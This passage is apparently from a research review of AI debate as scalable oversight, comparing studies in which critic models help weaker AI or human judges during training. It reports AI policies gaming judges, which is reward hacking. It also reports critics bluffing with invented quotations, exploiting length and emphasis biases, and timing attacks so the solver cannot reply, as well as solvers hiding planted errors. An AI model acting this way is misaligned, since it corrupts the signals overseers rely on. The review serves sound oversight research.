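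The correct answer is 704. A critic would only have needed to ask when letter 9 arrives, since it may already be done or may arrive at any point during the afternoon. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, there are $k + 2$ possibilities, and the answer is the sum of these over every possible set of remaining letters.

Tricks that fool the judge work on almost any problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the data, the run rewarded for correct answers lost more performance on new problems than the run rewarded by the judge. They concluded that convincing a judge generalizes more easily than solving problems correctly, because a judge tends to make the same errors on every problem. A policy could therefore learn to fool the judge everywhere after training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool.

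Late in debate training, the solver no longer showed most of these habits, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Kenton and colleagues also told the solver to give wrong answers and hide the mistakes. Its accuracy started far lower, but training raised it to about the usual peak, because it was easier to win by solving the problem than by defending a planted error. They call this a relatively mild test. A policy that had learned to deceive through earlier training might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

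### A weaker judge and a third turn

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The baseline policy exploited this judge very quickly. A critic slowed the decline in the judge's accuracy, and letting the solver reply to the critique slowed it further. With the solver's reply, the policy was nearly as accurate as it had been under the standard judge with one critique.

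The transcripts suggest why the solver's reply was useful. With the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from the solution or claimed that the solver had misread the problem. In one case it vaguely questioned a correct derivative, and the solver replied by restating the calculation and explaining why it was right. But the solver's replies also relied on capital letters, bold text and accusations, so they gave it another chance to manipulate the judge. With the standard judge, adding the reply showed no benefit in preliminary experiments.

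The judge's accuracy started lower in the weak-judge runs with three turns than in the standard runs with two, but it declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more for keeping a policy accurate than the judge's initial accuracy, although a less accurate judge does slow learning. Reward models in Greenblatt's argument likewise only have to last until the next refit.

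### Critics that exploit the judge

Debate worked in these runs only after the researchers limited critiques to 50 to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and won on almost every problem because the judge was biased toward length. The policy's accuracy then collapsed, as in the example of the critique that always wins.

The 150-word limit may leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle mistake, and it did not stop the bluffing. Kenton and colleagues had told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, regardless of its prompt, because it got no reward for conceding. They expect critics to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

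This happened in a similar experiment by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026). They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition math, with a weaker 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a four-turn version, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

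The solver's answers nevertheless improved more than with the judge alone, though less than when the reward was based on the correct answers. This can happen if the judge still rejects wrong solutions more often than correct ones, as in the example of the bluffing critique. However, each method was run only once, and the methods were hard to tell apart with a stronger judge.

Either of two differences could explain why the judge held up in one experiment and not in the other, and no experiment has varied them separately. First, Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve and check most of its problems, which they think is why Wells and colleagues restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens. With so little mathematics left to learn, persuasion may have been the easier way for the critic to raise its reward. Second, the critiques could be several times longer than 150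 words.

### Whether the critic has to train

Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment asked whether the critic needs to improve at all. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), they replaced reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which let them optimize each role separately. For each of 28 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, which cost about $500 per problem. A weaker open-weight model then estimated the probability that each solution was correct.

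On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone yielded less accurate solutions as $n$ increased. Letting the judge read a critique removed this effect. But giving the judge the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one barely changed the accuracy of the chosen solutions. In a follow-up analysis, most of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging the judge's scores across many ordinary critiques.

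The results behind this average varied by problem. On five of the ten programming problems, stronger critiques helped because they contained a working counterexample, an input on which the program fails. On another problem, even the strongest critique had no working counterexample, and optimizing the critic made the choice of solutions worse. Letting the solver reply helped on programming and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs, where giving the solver more time to think worked better.

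Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that the critic has to train alongside the solver. In their preliminary runs, debate with a fixed critic did no better than the judge alone.

Both results could be right, because the two experiments moved the solver very different distances. Gould and colleagues' strongest selection, best-of-20, moved it only about 2 nats. A fixed critic may be good enough over that distance and still fail during a long training run, as a fixed reward model does. Gould and colleagues suggest that a better critic might help only once the solver has begun to exploit the ordinary one. They also note that their method treats each problem separately, so it can't detect tricks that a policy would learn to use on every problem.

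### Whether the judge uses the help

A good critique is useful only if it improves the judge's verdict. Elasky and colleagues studied whether critiques do this, without training any model. A stronger model solved programming problems and visual puzzles, a critic could agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. They tested five pairs of strong and weak models and scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions.

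The critic raised this measure by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and had no clear effect for the other two. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. With the critic's help, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarize the critique instead of checking it. For example, one judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the reviewed correct verdicts without a critic, but in 16% to 31% with one.

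In all five pairs, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so the study can't show which matters more. The second condition depends on the judge, but the first should become easier to meet as the policy improves and the judge stays the same. This supports the idea that assistance helps more as the policy improves.

An experiment by Kenton and colleagues shows how much the judge can limit the benefit of a critic. They kept the solver fixed and trained only the critic, using correct answers. The critic learned to identify correct solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the frozen judge to the right verdict. The judge may have been too noisy to learn from, or may have changed its verdicts too rarely. If so, a critic that was better at assessing solutions would not help the judge much more.

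Elasky and colleagues also found that exchanges after the first critique added nothing. But their critic was not rewarded for winning, so the judge seldom faced bluffs like those that made a third turn useful in training.

| Study | Optimization | Critic | Effect on the judge | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, both roles | Rewarded for winning, short word limit | Accuracy holds up | Better, and lasting |
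| Wells and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, both roles | Rewarded for winning, longer turns | Rejects more correct answers | Better with a weak judge |
| Gould and colleagues | Best-of-n, each role separately | Told to attack | Harder to exploit on two of three tasks | Usually better |
| Elasky and colleagues | None | Free to agree | Better in three of five pairs | Not measured |

On problems with checkable answers, these studies support adding a critic when the judge is weaker than the policy. They don't show that a critic helps more as the policy gets stronger, because none of them trained policies of different capability against the same judge. They also don't establish whether a critic helps on tasks such as open-ended research, where it may be harder than in mathematics to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

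### People as judges

All four studies used AI judges, and people may respond differently. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, while questioning a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer, did not raise it.

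Among AI judges with no assigned starting belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Results with AI judges may therefore understate how much debate would help people.

But these debaters had not trained to persuade anyone. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested debates in which one side exploited a cognitive bias. Judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies sided with that debater in 2 of 8 cases, while other judges did so in 119 of 188. Training with rewards from people could teach debaters to exploit such biases, just as the critics in the AI experiments learned to exploit their judges' preference for length and emphatic language.

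### Debate compared with fresh labels

Kenton and colleagues write that debate is more likely than online updates to the reward model to keep working as models become more capable, because debate uses the policy itself to help the judge. No experiment in their paper or its appendices tests this, because the judge that supplies the rewards stays frozen and is never refitted on the current policy's answers. Their claim is a reasoned opinion that depends on the judge being able to use better help.

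Kenton and colleagues' 45% isn't directly comparable to the 100% that Ye and Benton recovered with refitted judges, because Ye and Benton measured improvement from the untrained policy, while Kenton and colleagues measured it from the baseline's peak. If the math policy started at 65%, roughly what they describe, Ye and Benton's measure would give about 79% for debate and 62% for the judge alone. The tasks and models also differ. Ye and Benton's refits needed thousands of expert judgments. Debate needed no new labels during training, but it took more steps and more compute per step.

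Developers could also combine the two methods by having people judge a sample of current debates and refitting the AI judge on those verdicts. If the critic keeps the judge accurate for longer, developers could refit it less often and would need fewer labels overall. This would ease the shortage of labels that worries Gleave, provided that people can tell which side of a debate is right.
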